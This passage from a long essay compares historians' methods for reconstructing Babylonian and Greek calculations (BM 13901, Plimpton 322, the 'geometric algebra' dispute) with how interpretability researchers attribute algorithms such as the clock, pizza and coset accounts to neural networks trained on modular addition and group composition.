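x = √((b/2)² + c) − b/2.

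With b = 1 and c = 3/4, working out this formula takes exactly the five steps on the tablet.

In the introduction to a book on Babylonian algebra, Høyrup (2017) explains how the first decipherers arrived at this reading. They had to guess the operations from the results. If "raising" 3 to 4 produces 12, and "raising" 5 to 6 produces 30, then "raising" is presumably multiplication. By the early 1930s they were convinced that the scribes had known something very similar to our equations.

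Høyrup reads the same steps as instructions for cutting up areas and moving the pieces, as he shows in *BM 13901 #1*, a later chapter of his book on LibreTexts. The solver starts with a square of unknown side x and attaches a rectangle with sides x and 1. The rectangle's area is the same number as the side of the square, so the whole figure has an area of 3/4. The solver then cuts the rectangle into two strips, each x long and 1/2 wide, and moves the outer strip to an adjacent side of the square. This makes a larger square with a 1/2 by 1/2 corner missing. Filling in the corner adds 1/4 and brings the area to 1. The completed square therefore has a side of 1, and subtracting the width of the strip leaves x = 1/2.

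| Number | In the equation | In the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coefficient of x | The width of the attached rectangle |
| 1/2 | Half the coefficient | The width of each strip |
| 1/4 | The square of that half | The area of the missing corner |
| 1 | The right-hand side after adding 1/4 to both sides | The area of the completed square |
| 1 | Its square root | The side of the completed square |
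| 1/2 | The solution | The side of the original square |

The two readings give the same intermediate numbers and the same answer for any positive b and c, so at this level of detail they are strongly equivalent. But in the equation the numbers are all just numbers, whereas in the drawing some are lengths and others are areas.

Historians can sometimes decide between two readings of a calculation by looking at its intermediate numbers. Høyrup (2018), in *When is the algorithm concept pertinent*, recalls a dispute about an Egyptian papyrus in which a quantity and a seventh of it add up to 19. In 1877 August Eisenlohr wrote this as x/7 + x = 19. Four years later Léon Rodet argued that the scribe had used false position, which means trying a convenient number and then correcting it. Trying 7 gives 7 + 1 = 8, so one multiplies 7 by 19/8 to get the answer. Someone solving the equation would more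 likely get 8x = 133 and then divide, so 133 would appear in the working instead of 19/8. On the tablet BM 13901, the intermediate numbers are the same under both readings.

### Two additions and four multiplications

In a literal translation, the scribe "heaps" the area and the side, and calls the number 1 a "projection". The scribe then "breaks" it, makes the two halves "hold" each other, "joins" 1/4 to 3/4, and "tears out" 1/2 "from the inside of 1". The translators of the 1930s couldn't see how a number could stick out, so they translated "projection" as "unit" or "coefficient". They left out "the inside". Both expressions make sense in the drawing, where the rectangle projects from the square like part of a building, and the last step removes a piece from inside a line.

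Høyrup also found a pattern in the scribes' choice of words. "Heaping" combines two quantities into a total, even quantities of different kinds, such as an area and a length. "Joining" enlarges something that remains the same thing, as interest enlarges a bank deposit. The scribes never used "heaping" for filling in the missing corner. They also had two kinds of subtraction, one for removing a part from a whole and one for comparing separate quantities, and they distinguished an ordinary half from a half that could not be any other fraction, such as the radius as half the diameter.

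Historians had translated four Babylonian expressions as multiplication. Scribes used "steps of" for multiplying one number by another, "raising" for calculating a quantity such as a volume, "making hold" for constructing a rectangle from two lines, and "repeating" for physically doubling a figure. The Assyriologist François Thureau-Dangin treated them as synonyms because "there is only one multiplication", which, as Høyrup points out, assumes what he needed to prove. Anyone who identifies operations by their numerical results will treat these four as one, because they all give the same product for the same numbers.

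Høyrup accepts some synonyms. Scribes used "tear out" and "cut off" in strictly similar situations, so he counts them as names for one operation. Other people can apply the same test of usage, and it could have shown that he was wrong.

The literal meaning of a single word is weaker evidence, because technical terms can outlive the ideas behind them. We speak of the square of 3 without thinking of a figure, and Høyrup mentions that scribes still spoke of "detaching" a reciprocal long after they had stopped thinking of splitting a length into equal parts. Specialists also dispute some of the terms, including a noun that Høyrup connected with holding a rectangle but that may mean a number to hold in one's mind. The pattern of use is stronger evidence. Whoever wrote a new problem had to know which addition to use, and could have chosen by whether the step enlarged a figure or totalled two measurements.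 Schools could have preserved the pattern as a convention, but the geometric reading also explains why it took this form.

The geometric reading even explains the order of some steps. One problem, on a tablet at Yale, is to find two numbers whose product is 60 and whose difference is 7. Half the difference is 3½, its square is 12¼, adding 60 gives 72¼, and the square root of that is 8½. The two numbers are 8½ + 3½ = 12 and 8½ − 3½ = 5. The scribe names 12 first but does the subtraction before the addition. The order makes no difference in arithmetic, but in the geometric procedure the scribe has to remove a strip from one side before putting it back on another.

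### Mistakes that do not spread

Several Babylonian texts contain an error in the middle of a calculation, followed by the square root of the correct number. If the scribe had calculated the root from the number on the tablet, the root would have been wrong too. Høyrup concludes that teachers constructed these problems backwards from known answers.

This is as close as historians come to an intervention. Someone accidentally changed an intermediate value, and the next value did not change with it, so that next value was not calculated from the written step. The texts still set out a correct method, and students may well have followed it, but the person who wrote them didn't find those answers that way.

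Another mistake suggests the use of equipment that the tablets don't show. In one text, the calculator counted a partial product of 25 and 1 twice. Høyrup takes this as evidence that the calculator added up partial products on some kind of reckoning board, where it would be easy to enter one twice.

### Did the scribes write algorithms?

In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Knuth concluded from translations of such tablets that "the Babylonian procedures are genuine algorithms". The scribes multiplied by a factor even when it was 1, which would be pointless in a single calculation but makes sense in a general procedure. Knuth therefore thought they had included the numbers only to illustrate the method.

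However, Knuth found no branching in the procedures, that is, no instructions that depend on earlier results. A computer scientist wants to see such instructions, so Knuth read a series of interest calculations as if it contained a loop that runs until a condition holds. According to Høyrup, those texts are as linear as the others, so the loop was a projection. Knuth said openly that he wanted to make computer science respectable by showing how deep its roots were.

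Høyrup's more general objection is that Knuth confused an example with a rule. Someone who follows one path through a branching flow chart has not shown the whole chart. Babylonian teachers mostly taught through worked examples and expected students to adapt them.

Problem 14 on BM 13901 contains evidence for both views. It leads to a figure with two strips, each 1/18 wide. A scribe who mechanically applied the method of problem 1 would add the widths to get 1/9 and then halve the sum to get 1/18 again. This scribe uses 1/18 straight away, apparently realizing that the doubling and halving cancel out. Yet at the end the same scribe multiplies 1/2 by 1 to find a side. This looks like Knuth's general procedure, but it may also mark the step from the third square to the first, since the problem expresses two squares in terms of a third. The shortcut is the better evidence, because it shows that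 at least this scribe understood the method well enough to depart from it.

That also counts against the opposite extreme, the historian Morris Kline's view that the Babylonians kept using their methods simply because they worked. Someone with only a recipe would not know which steps were safe to skip. Høyrup (2010) criticizes Kline's view in *Old Babylonian Algebra and What It Teaches Us*.

Høyrup thinks "algorithm" is the right word for some other traditions. The Chinese *Nine Chapters* often gives an abstract rule first and then problems that follow it. In thirteenth-century Europe, Sacrobosco taught addition with a branch, where the next step depends on whether two digits add up to less than ten, exactly ten or more. Babylonian multiplication was less standardized. To multiply 50 by 50, one student might remember the answer from a table, while another might work out 25 times 100. If the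 steps depended on what each student had memorized, no single algorithm describes what all of them did.

A strict algorithmic reading can also create errors. In the sixteenth century, Simon Stevin taught how to extract square roots through worked examples. Two modern authors applied one of them rigidly to 331,781 and concluded that his technique was flawed. The first digit of the root is 5, which leaves 817 for the next step. Dividing by 100 suggests 8 as the second digit, but 8 × 108 = 864, which is more than 817, so one has to try 7. Høyrup argues that Stevin would have made this adjustment himself and that the flaw is in the modern reading. He is probably right, because the adjustment is a familiar part of the method, but none of Stevin's examples required it, so this is an inference about what Stevin would have done.

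The historian Jim Ritter avoids much of this trouble by limiting his claims. He writes out Babylonian calculations as schemes of numerical operations, which makes their structure easy to compare. He explicitly leaves aside what "projection" means, because the schemes only cover its function in the calculation. The schemes accurately describe the numerical steps, and are misleading only if someone reads them as a description of what the scribes had in mind.

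### The dispute over Greek "geometric algebra"

Euclid's *Elements* contains no calculations like those on BM 13901, but some of its theorems look like algebra when written in symbols. The first proposition of Book II, for example, becomes a(b + c + d) = ab + ac + ad. *What is “geometric algebra”, and what has it been in historiography?* (Høyrup, 2017) traces the phrase "geometric algebra" to Hans Georg Zeuthen, who used it in the 1880s. Zeuthen meant that the Greeks used geometry for what we do with algebra. He explained that the formula merely expresses how parallel lines cut a rectangle into smaller ones. Many later readers overlooked this and took him to mean that Euclid had been doing algebra in disguise.

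Sabetai Unguru argued in *On the Need to Rewrite the History of Greek Mathematics* (1975) that the Greeks could not have thought in algebra and written only geometry, because different ways of thinking imply different ways of expression. One of his examples is a theorem that every second term after the 1 in the sequence 1, a, a², a³, a⁴, ... is a square. Euclid needed several earlier results to prove it. The theorem seems obvious in modern notation, so Unguru concluded that the notation hides what Euclid achieved.

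Three mathematicians soon replied. B. L. van der Waerden, in *Defence of a "shocking" point of view*, wrote that he and his colleagues had looked for a geometrical problem that could have led to the first four theorems of Book II, and found none of any interest. He thought algebra explained the theorems well, so he adopted that explanation. Hans Freudenthal regarded Book V, on ratios, as purely algebraic. Weil, in *Who Betrayed Euclid?*, was ruder, writing that "it is well to know mathematics before concerning oneself with its history".

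Van der Waerden's argument is the most substantial of these, but its strength depends on how hard he had looked for a geometrical purpose. Failing to think of one is only weak evidence that Euclid had none. Weil's remark is good advice, but it leaves open whether Euclid used algebra.

Most historians had sided with Unguru by 2015. *In defence of geometrical algebra* (Blåsjö, 2015) argues that they did so without good arguments. Blåsjö points out that people often think in one way and write in another, as when mathematicians find a result using infinitely small quantities and then publish a proof without them. Algebraic notation doesn't make Euclid's theorem trivial either, because seeing that a⁴ is a square requires the rule that a⁴ = (a²)², which somebody has to prove.

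Unguru and his colleague David Rowe also noted that the Greeks never added quantities of different kinds, such as an area and a length, and inferred that they had no general concept of number. Blåsjö replies that not doing something is different from being unable to do it. Someone can know that 10 and 3 make 13 without ever wanting to add ten dollars to three apples. This reply is fair, but BM 13901 does add an area to a length, which shows at least that the Greek restriction was not inevitable.

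The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "geometric algebra". Blåsjö defines it as the ability to reason in a way that is "functionally equivalent" to ours wherever an algebraic reading seems natural. Much of Unguru's evidence concerns the steps and concepts in Euclid's text, and a difference in steps can't refute a claim about function. But Blåsjö also says that this reasoning was abstract and did not depend on visualizing figures, which is a claim about how the Greeks thought. If Euclid may have had algebraic thoughts and presented them geometrically for rigour or tradition, as Blåsjö replies, then no feature of the presentation could count against this claim. It remains possible, as he says, but it needs evidence like that from the two Babylonian additions, and a polished set of proofs may not contain any.

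Blåsjö also rejects Unguru and Rowe's distinction between knowing how to complete a square and having the quadratic formula. He calls the two computationally equivalent, since we derive the formula by completing the square. Both do give the same numbers, but the solution to problem 14 skips a step that someone with only the formula would have carried out, so the difference can affect which steps a person takes.

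### Choosing the closer modern method

In *Mathematical Conquerors, Unguru Polarity, and the Task of History*, Katz (2020) takes no side on Greek geometry but defends using modern mathematics in history. Unguru accepted only ordinary language for describing Greek work. Katz quotes another historian's complaint that Unguru never explained why modern words are acceptable when Renaissance algebra is not.

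Katz separates the procedures of past mathematicians from their ontology, the kinds of objects they thought they were working with. His main example is Gottfried Leibniz, who developed calculus with infinitesimals, nonzero quantities smaller than any positive ordinary number. To find how fast x² grows, one increases x by an infinitesimal dx, which increases x² by 2x·dx + dx². Dividing by dx gives 2x + dx, and dropping the negligible dx leaves 2x. In the nineteenth century, Karl Weierstrass and others replaced this reasoning with statements about ordinary numbers. For example, the result can be brought as close to 2x as desired by making the increase in x small enough. In the twentieth century, Abraham Robinson made infinitesimals rigorous.

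Some historians read Leibniz's infinitesimals as shorthand for statements like those of Weierstrass. Katz argues that Robinson's method is a better proxy, or modern stand-in, for Leibniz's procedures. Leibniz distinguished "assignable" numbers from "inassignable" ones like dx, and Robinson's theory has a similar distinction while Weierstrass's has none. Leibniz also wrote that his infinitesimals violate the principle that enough copies of a smaller quantity will always exceed a larger one. He didn't know the set theory behind Robinson's system, but he didn't know the foundations of Weierstrass's approach either.

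Comparing two proxies step by step is better than using whichever one is familiar, but it can only show which of the two is closer to the ancient procedure, and a third might be closer still. The result also depends on which steps count as important, so historians who start from different passages may rank the proxies differently.

### How the numbers on Plimpton 322 came about

Eleanor Robson did more to state her standards in advance. In *Neither Sherlock Holmes nor Babylon* (2001), she examined Plimpton 322, a broken Babylonian tablet with a table of fifteen rows. Two of the columns give the short side and diagonal of a rectangle for each row. The first row has 119 and 169, which fit a long side of 120, since 119² + 120² = 169². The tablet contains no worked solution, so historians have to infer how the scribe found these numbers.

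One theory is that the scribe started with two whole numbers p and q and calculated p² − q², 2pq and p² + q². If p = 12 and q = 5, this gives 119, 120 and 169. Another is that the scribe started with a number and its reciprocal, here 12/5 and 5/12. Half their difference is 119/120 and half their sum is 169/120, and multiplying by 120 gives the same 119 and 169. A third theory is that the tablet is a trigonometric table, because the ratios of the sides change fairly steadily from row to row.

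Robson proposed six criteria for judging such theories:

- Historical sensitivity: the theory does not impose concepts foreign to the period.
- Cultural consistency: it fits what we know of other mathematics from the same time and place.
- Calculational plausibility: it uses methods that the scribes could have carried out.
- Physical reality: it respects the tablet as an object, including what could have been on the missing part.
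- Textual completeness: it explains the headings as well as the numbers.
- Tabular order: it explains the arrangement of the rows and columns.

She rejected the trigonometric theory mainly because scribes of this period had no concept of a measured angle. The theory with p and q gives the right numbers but no natural reason for the order of the rows. The reciprocal theory produces the rows in the right order when the numbers are taken from largest to smallest. Scribes learned tables of reciprocals at school, and the method resembles the one on BM 13901. A rectangle whose sides are a number and its reciprocal has an area of 1, and cutting and moving a strip turns it into a large square with a small square missing. The heading of the first column mentions tearing out 1 to obtain the short side, and (169/120)² − 1 does equal (119/120)².

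This is a strong case, and it rests on evidence that the numbers alone could not provide. The criteria still require judgment. Cultural consistency, for example, favours ordinary methods, so it would count against the correct reconstruction if a scribe had invented something new. The criteria are also unweighted, so a historian has no rule for comparing a theory that explains the headings but not the order with one that does the reverse.

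### What interpreters can borrow from historians

Textual completeness applies to networks almost unchanged. The translators who left out "the inside" got a smoother calculation by omitting evidence against their reading. A researcher who reports only the units that behave like a carry can make the same mistake, and should also account for the units that affect the answer in other ways. The order of steps matters too, because a network's layers run in a fixed sequence. If an algorithm needs the carry before it can find the tens digit, the carry has to be available by the layer that computes that digit. Calculational plausibility depends on what the network can do in one step, and each unit can only add up weighted inputs and apply a fixed function.

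Errors are even more useful for studying networks than for studying tablets. Historians depend on the revealing mistakes that scribes happened to make, while researchers can collect thousands of a network's wrong answers and cause more. An interchange intervention is in effect a deliberate error. If the rest of the calculation doesn't respond to it, the calculation didn't depend on the altered value, as with the square roots that came out right after a wrong step. But scribes made their errors during normal work, whereas an intervention can push a network into a state it never reaches by itself.

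Cultural consistency is less reliable as evidence about networks. Scribes learned from teachers and copied each other's problems, so the method on one tablet is evidence about the method on another. Networks may share a design and training data, but they start from different random weights and may not learn the same method. Finding an algorithm in one network is a good reason to test for it in another, but it doesn't replace the test. Similarly, the training data may explain why a network learned to add without showing which steps it uses.

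Høyrup's use of vocabulary as evidence applies only partly to networks. A unit has no everyday meaning from before the researcher named it, so researchers can't ask the equivalent of what "projection" meant to a builder. But Høyrup's better evidence was the pattern of use, and networks have such patterns. A network might use separate parts for operations that we consider the same, such as adding prices and adding dates. Unlike Høyrup, researchers can then swap the parts to see whether one can replace the other. If not, a description that merges them loses a distinction, just as "multiplication" did.

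Historical sensitivity does not carry over to neural networks. Skinner's criterion is that we can't say people meant something they could never have accepted as a description of what they meant. It applies only to someone who could accept or reject a description. A small network trained on sums has no concepts of its own. A language model will answer questions about its method, but its answer is one more output, and researchers would have to test whether it has any connection with the steps the model carries out. So nobody can object that a concept was unavailable to the network, and researchers lose a safeguard. Robson could rule out measured angles, whatever the numbers on the tablet were, because the concept was unavailable to the tablet's author. With a network, researchers have to limit interpretations by restricting the mapping and by running tests that the hypothesis could fail. Rorty's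 advice to keep rational and historical reconstruction apart still applies, since how a network could sensibly add is a separate question from how it does.

The difference matters for a case like BM 13901. Suppose researchers show through interventions that a network solves x² + bx = c by halving b, squaring the half, adding c, taking the root and subtracting the half. One researcher says the network uses the quadratic formula, and another says it completes a square. For the scribe, which description is right was a question of fact, because a person may picture a figure and treat areas and lengths differently. For the network, both descriptions imply the same result whichever of these numbers the researchers change. Unless they find that the network handles areas and lengths differently, there is no factual difference between the two descriptions, and listing the five steps is more accurate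 than choosing a name.

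## Modular addition: one task, several readings

Modular addition is a short calculation that several groups of interpretability researchers have read in different ways, much as historians have with BM 13901. It works like addition on a clock face, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because we drop the twelve. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7. The task suits close study because it has few possible inputs. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 pairs, so researchers can run a network on all of them.

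### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on 30% of these pairs. Each transformer handles the two numbers at separate positions. Its attention layer combines information from different positions, and a layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score.

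Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network added angles, a method that later papers call the clock. It places the numbers evenly around a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go around the circle once, and with k = 2 each step is twice as long, so they go around twice. The network stores the cosine and sine of wa and wb and combines them by the school formula

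cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, each step is 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, a full turn plus 51.4°, which is the position of 1. In cosines and sines, (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, the cosine of 51.4°. The scores are:

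| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Wave with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The first wave alone puts the right answer only 0.38 ahead of its neighbors. The second wave also peaks at 1 but is low at 0 and 2, so the lead grows to 1.60. The waves reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

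### What the first evidence supported

The first evidence came from the weights. Any pattern over 113 numbers can be broken into waves of 56 frequencies. Only six of these were noticeably present in the weights that encode the inputs, and only five in later layers, whereas random weights would have been spread over all 56. This is good evidence that the network places numbers on circles, but not of what it does with them.

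The weights from the ReLU units to the scores pick out just ten combinations of units, two for each of the five frequencies. Across all inputs, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93–98% of the variation in the values of these combinations. So the network had the angle of the sum by this stage and used it in its last step. It was less clear how the earlier layers had combined the two separate angles. A formula with products of sines and cosines fitted the activations of most ReLU units well, but that doesn't explain how the network produces them.

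Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any of the five increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten combinations from the activations, the network did worse than uniform guessing. These results establish that the network depends on the five frequencies, but they don't show that it uses the clock, because any algorithm that uses the same circles would fail in the same way without them.

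The last kind of evidence came from training. These networks "grok", meaning that they get their training pairs right early on, do badly on all other pairs for a long time, and then abruptly improve on those, in this case after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network depended on the five frequencies during training. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorized answers without using the frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them more and more, even for the training pairs, but still did badly on new pairs. It improved abruptly only afterwards, as training, which penalizes large weights, removed the memorized answers. The attribution thus helped to explain the abrupt improvement, which had not been built into it. But this evidence, too, is about the frequencies and not about how the network combines two angles.

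### The pizza

The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which is awkward for a network that mostly adds up weighted inputs. Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues described an algorithm that avoids multiplication in *The Clock and the Pizza*. It starts with the same circle but takes the point halfway between a and b. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. These lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

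The line's direction is t = w(a + b)/2, half the angle of the sum. To double it, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for c comes out as approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. Modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all give 1. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 every time, whereas the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. Pairs on opposite sides of the circle are the worst case. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a single pizza can't tell which pair it has. A network needs several frequencies to cover for one another.

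Zhong and colleagues compared two networks with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always weighted both numbers equally. When they kept only one circle in the second network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. At certain distances between a and b, it fell to zero, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variation in the remaining scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the distance. The clock therefore still seemed right for networks like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied, but it was wrong for a very similar network trained on the same sums.

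A formula can explain 75% of the variation in a network's scores and still be the wrong one. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that the clock formula explains 81% of the variation in ideal pizza scores, and that the pizza formula explains the same share for ideal clock scores. Nanda and colleagues reported 95% for the clock formula, so their network's scores didn't come from pizzas alone, though a mixture of clocks and pizzas might have produced that figure.

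In the pizza paper, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was 6–12% for deeper ones, so neither algorithm described most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues defined the pizza algorithm by the distance factor in the scores rather than by a particular circuit, because many ways of combining the two inputs symmetrically produce that factor. They traced the steps through the weights of only one network, in which 44 units together doubled the angle. For the other networks, "pizza" describes a pattern in the outputs that different internal steps could produce.

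### One algorithm above both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are both cases of a more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of candidates, called a coset, and only 10 is in both sets.

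This exact method needs a modulus with smaller factors other than 1, and 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. In the example modulo 7, the first wave is positive for 0, 1 and 2, and the second for 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 is in both sets.

In trained networks of several designs, with one to four layers, a first-layer unit's total input before ReLU was nearly always a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. Replacing the units with such waves left accuracy intact over a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, in line with a theorem about how many a network needs for the correct answer to score clearly above the others. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks more often learned frequencies that give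 exact cosets.

Sun and Toneva proved that all algorithms for a function coincide at some level of detail, so we can always unify two of them. The resulting abstraction is useful only if it predicts something that the correct answers alone don't. This one does. If the network used column addition, for example, we would have no reason to expect waves in the first layer or a number of frequencies that grows so slowly. But the abstraction doesn't specify how the network gets from two separate angles to the angle of their sum, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. Neither earlier attribution became false, because the two are still competing accounts at that more detailed level, even though they are variants of the same algorithm at the abstract one.

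The name is more questionable. There are no exact remainders to combine when the modulus is prime, and narrowing down the answer with approximate cosets is hard to distinguish from the interference between waves that Nanda and colleagues had already described. One-layer networks that don't learn their own encoding of the inputs are an exception, because they use about p/2 frequencies rather than a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why other networks differ.

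Their work does fill a gap in the original account. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to the units' activations, while McCracken and colleagues fitted sums of waves to the totals before ReLU. Both fits can be right, because applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of them, so the ReLU units can do much of the multiplication that the clock requires.

### Whether any network is a clock

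In Zhong and colleagues' version of the clock, which is more specific than Nanda and colleagues', attention produces the angle of the sum, so what reaches the ReLU units should depend only on a + b. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, tested this on the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a group of units with the same frequency, more than 99% of the variation in the totals before ReLU lay in a plane, where the inputs formed the pizza's disc rather than the clock's circle. They then trained 703 one-layer networks of each of four designs and found that the units in supposed clocks and pizzas behaved almost identically, responding most strongly when a and b were close together. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

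On this evidence, the specific version of the claim was false, since attention does not finish adding the angles. Nanda and colleagues had originally claimed only that the attention and ReLU layers together compute the angle of the sum, and the new results do not contradict that.

This doesn't show that the two designs work identically. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a small but statistically clear difference between them, and a few units in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum. A component with little variation can also have a large effect on the output. An interchange intervention would be more informative than measuring variation. While the network processes 4 + 4 modulo 7, one could give the units of one frequency the totals they receive for 2 + 6. The scores should stay the same if these totals carry only the sum, but the score for 1 should fall if they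 carry the midpoint.

The outputs alone can't show which algorithm a network uses. Zhong and colleagues proposed a measure of how little the output scores depend on the distance between a and b, and they counted networks below 0.6 as pizzas. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained with several learning rules all measured between 0.976 and 0.990, so they were not pizzas by this standard. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also got high values from a design that keeps a and b separate until the ReLU units. It sends those units four coordinates, two for each number, which is neither the clock's circle nor the pizza's disc. A high value is therefore evidence that a network is not a pizza, but it doesn't establish that the network is a clock.

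Researchers have since used the same wave analysis on other networks and tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that image-generating networks also add through periodic features. For multiplication modulo p, the result of the analysis depends on how the numbers are ordered. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) ordered them by size and found that networks used all the frequencies about equally, which left no short list to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead ordered them by their exponents as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so one can multiply 2 = 3² by 6 = 3³ by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵ = 5. With this ordering, a few frequencies were again enough, and the network turned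 out to multiply by adding exponents on a circle. The earlier observation was accurate, but the suggestion that multiplication needs a different and less interpretable algorithm was wrong, because ordering the numbers by size had hidden the network's structure.

### Shuffling cards

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks on groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. With these shuffles, a network gets two of them and must name the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one after the other.

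In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalized the clock to such tasks. Every group has representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds the angles. In the general algorithm, the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the shuffle whose reverse undoes the product. The evidence resembled that for the clock. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and discarding the rest reduced the loss by 70%.

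Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. In their account, a typical unit checks whether a certain card ends up in a certain place. The first shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where it puts the card. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which position's card it moves to the target place. The two numbers add to zero when, and only when, the second shuffle picks up the card from where the first one left it. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to detect them. Twenty-five such checks, one for each card and place, are enough to identify the combined shuffle. The shuffles that put a given card in a given place form a coset, so on this reading the network works with cosets and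 doesn't multiply matrices.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both groups had described the units correctly. Chughtai and colleagues had found that each unit draws on a single representation, and Stander and colleagues had found that each unit is nearly constant on cosets. Both facts follow if the representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors and each unit handles one pair of these vectors. For four cards, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five, they can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. This also explains why networks learn one representation of the five-card group much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The more common one needs at least 5 vectors, and so at least 25 units, while the other needs at least 10 vectors and 100 units.

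The earlier attributions described single units well but left out how the units combine, which an algorithm has to include. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain the multiplication in the ReLU layer, and many choices of weights would fit the description by Stander and colleagues without giving right answers. More recent theoretical papers accept the combined account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the two readings as unified and derives a closely related property in its own construction. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies why such features arise, using a simplified training procedure in which the network is trained on every possible pair.

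### Explanations that shorten a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the competing accounts by how much each one helped to prove a network's accuracy. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but this takes a long time. An explanation that captures how the network works should permit a shorter proof. For example, if a unit responds the same way to every member of a coset, a proof needs to check only one of them. One can therefore score an explanation by the accuracy it guarantees and the computation the proof takes.

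The proof has to remain valid even if the explanation is wrong. A program first uses the explanation to build an idealized network and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in that network. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. An input counts as correct only if the right answer's lead is larger than the greatest possible difference. A bad explanation weakens the guarantee because fewer inputs pass this test.

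Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 networks that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. The more of this explanation a proof used, the shorter it was:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
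| Separate the network's pathways and check each one | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on the numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee fell because the explanation was incomplete. The proof had to assume the worst about whatever the explanation left out, and such assumptions build up from one part of the network to the next. An explanation can therefore be mostly true and still give a weak guarantee.

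Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card group. Running all inputs took 2.20 seconds per network, and the proof based on sets of vectors took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Inspection showed that many of the networks in that half departed from the explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no unit. The older observations about representations and cosets held for all 100 networks, so these departures might have gone unnoticed without the proofs.

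The proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. This is weaker evidence against the coset account than it seems, because Wu and colleagues had to translate a rival's informal explanation into a proof, and they admit that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. Their other result is more damaging. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing these interventions is therefore little evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have counted against it.

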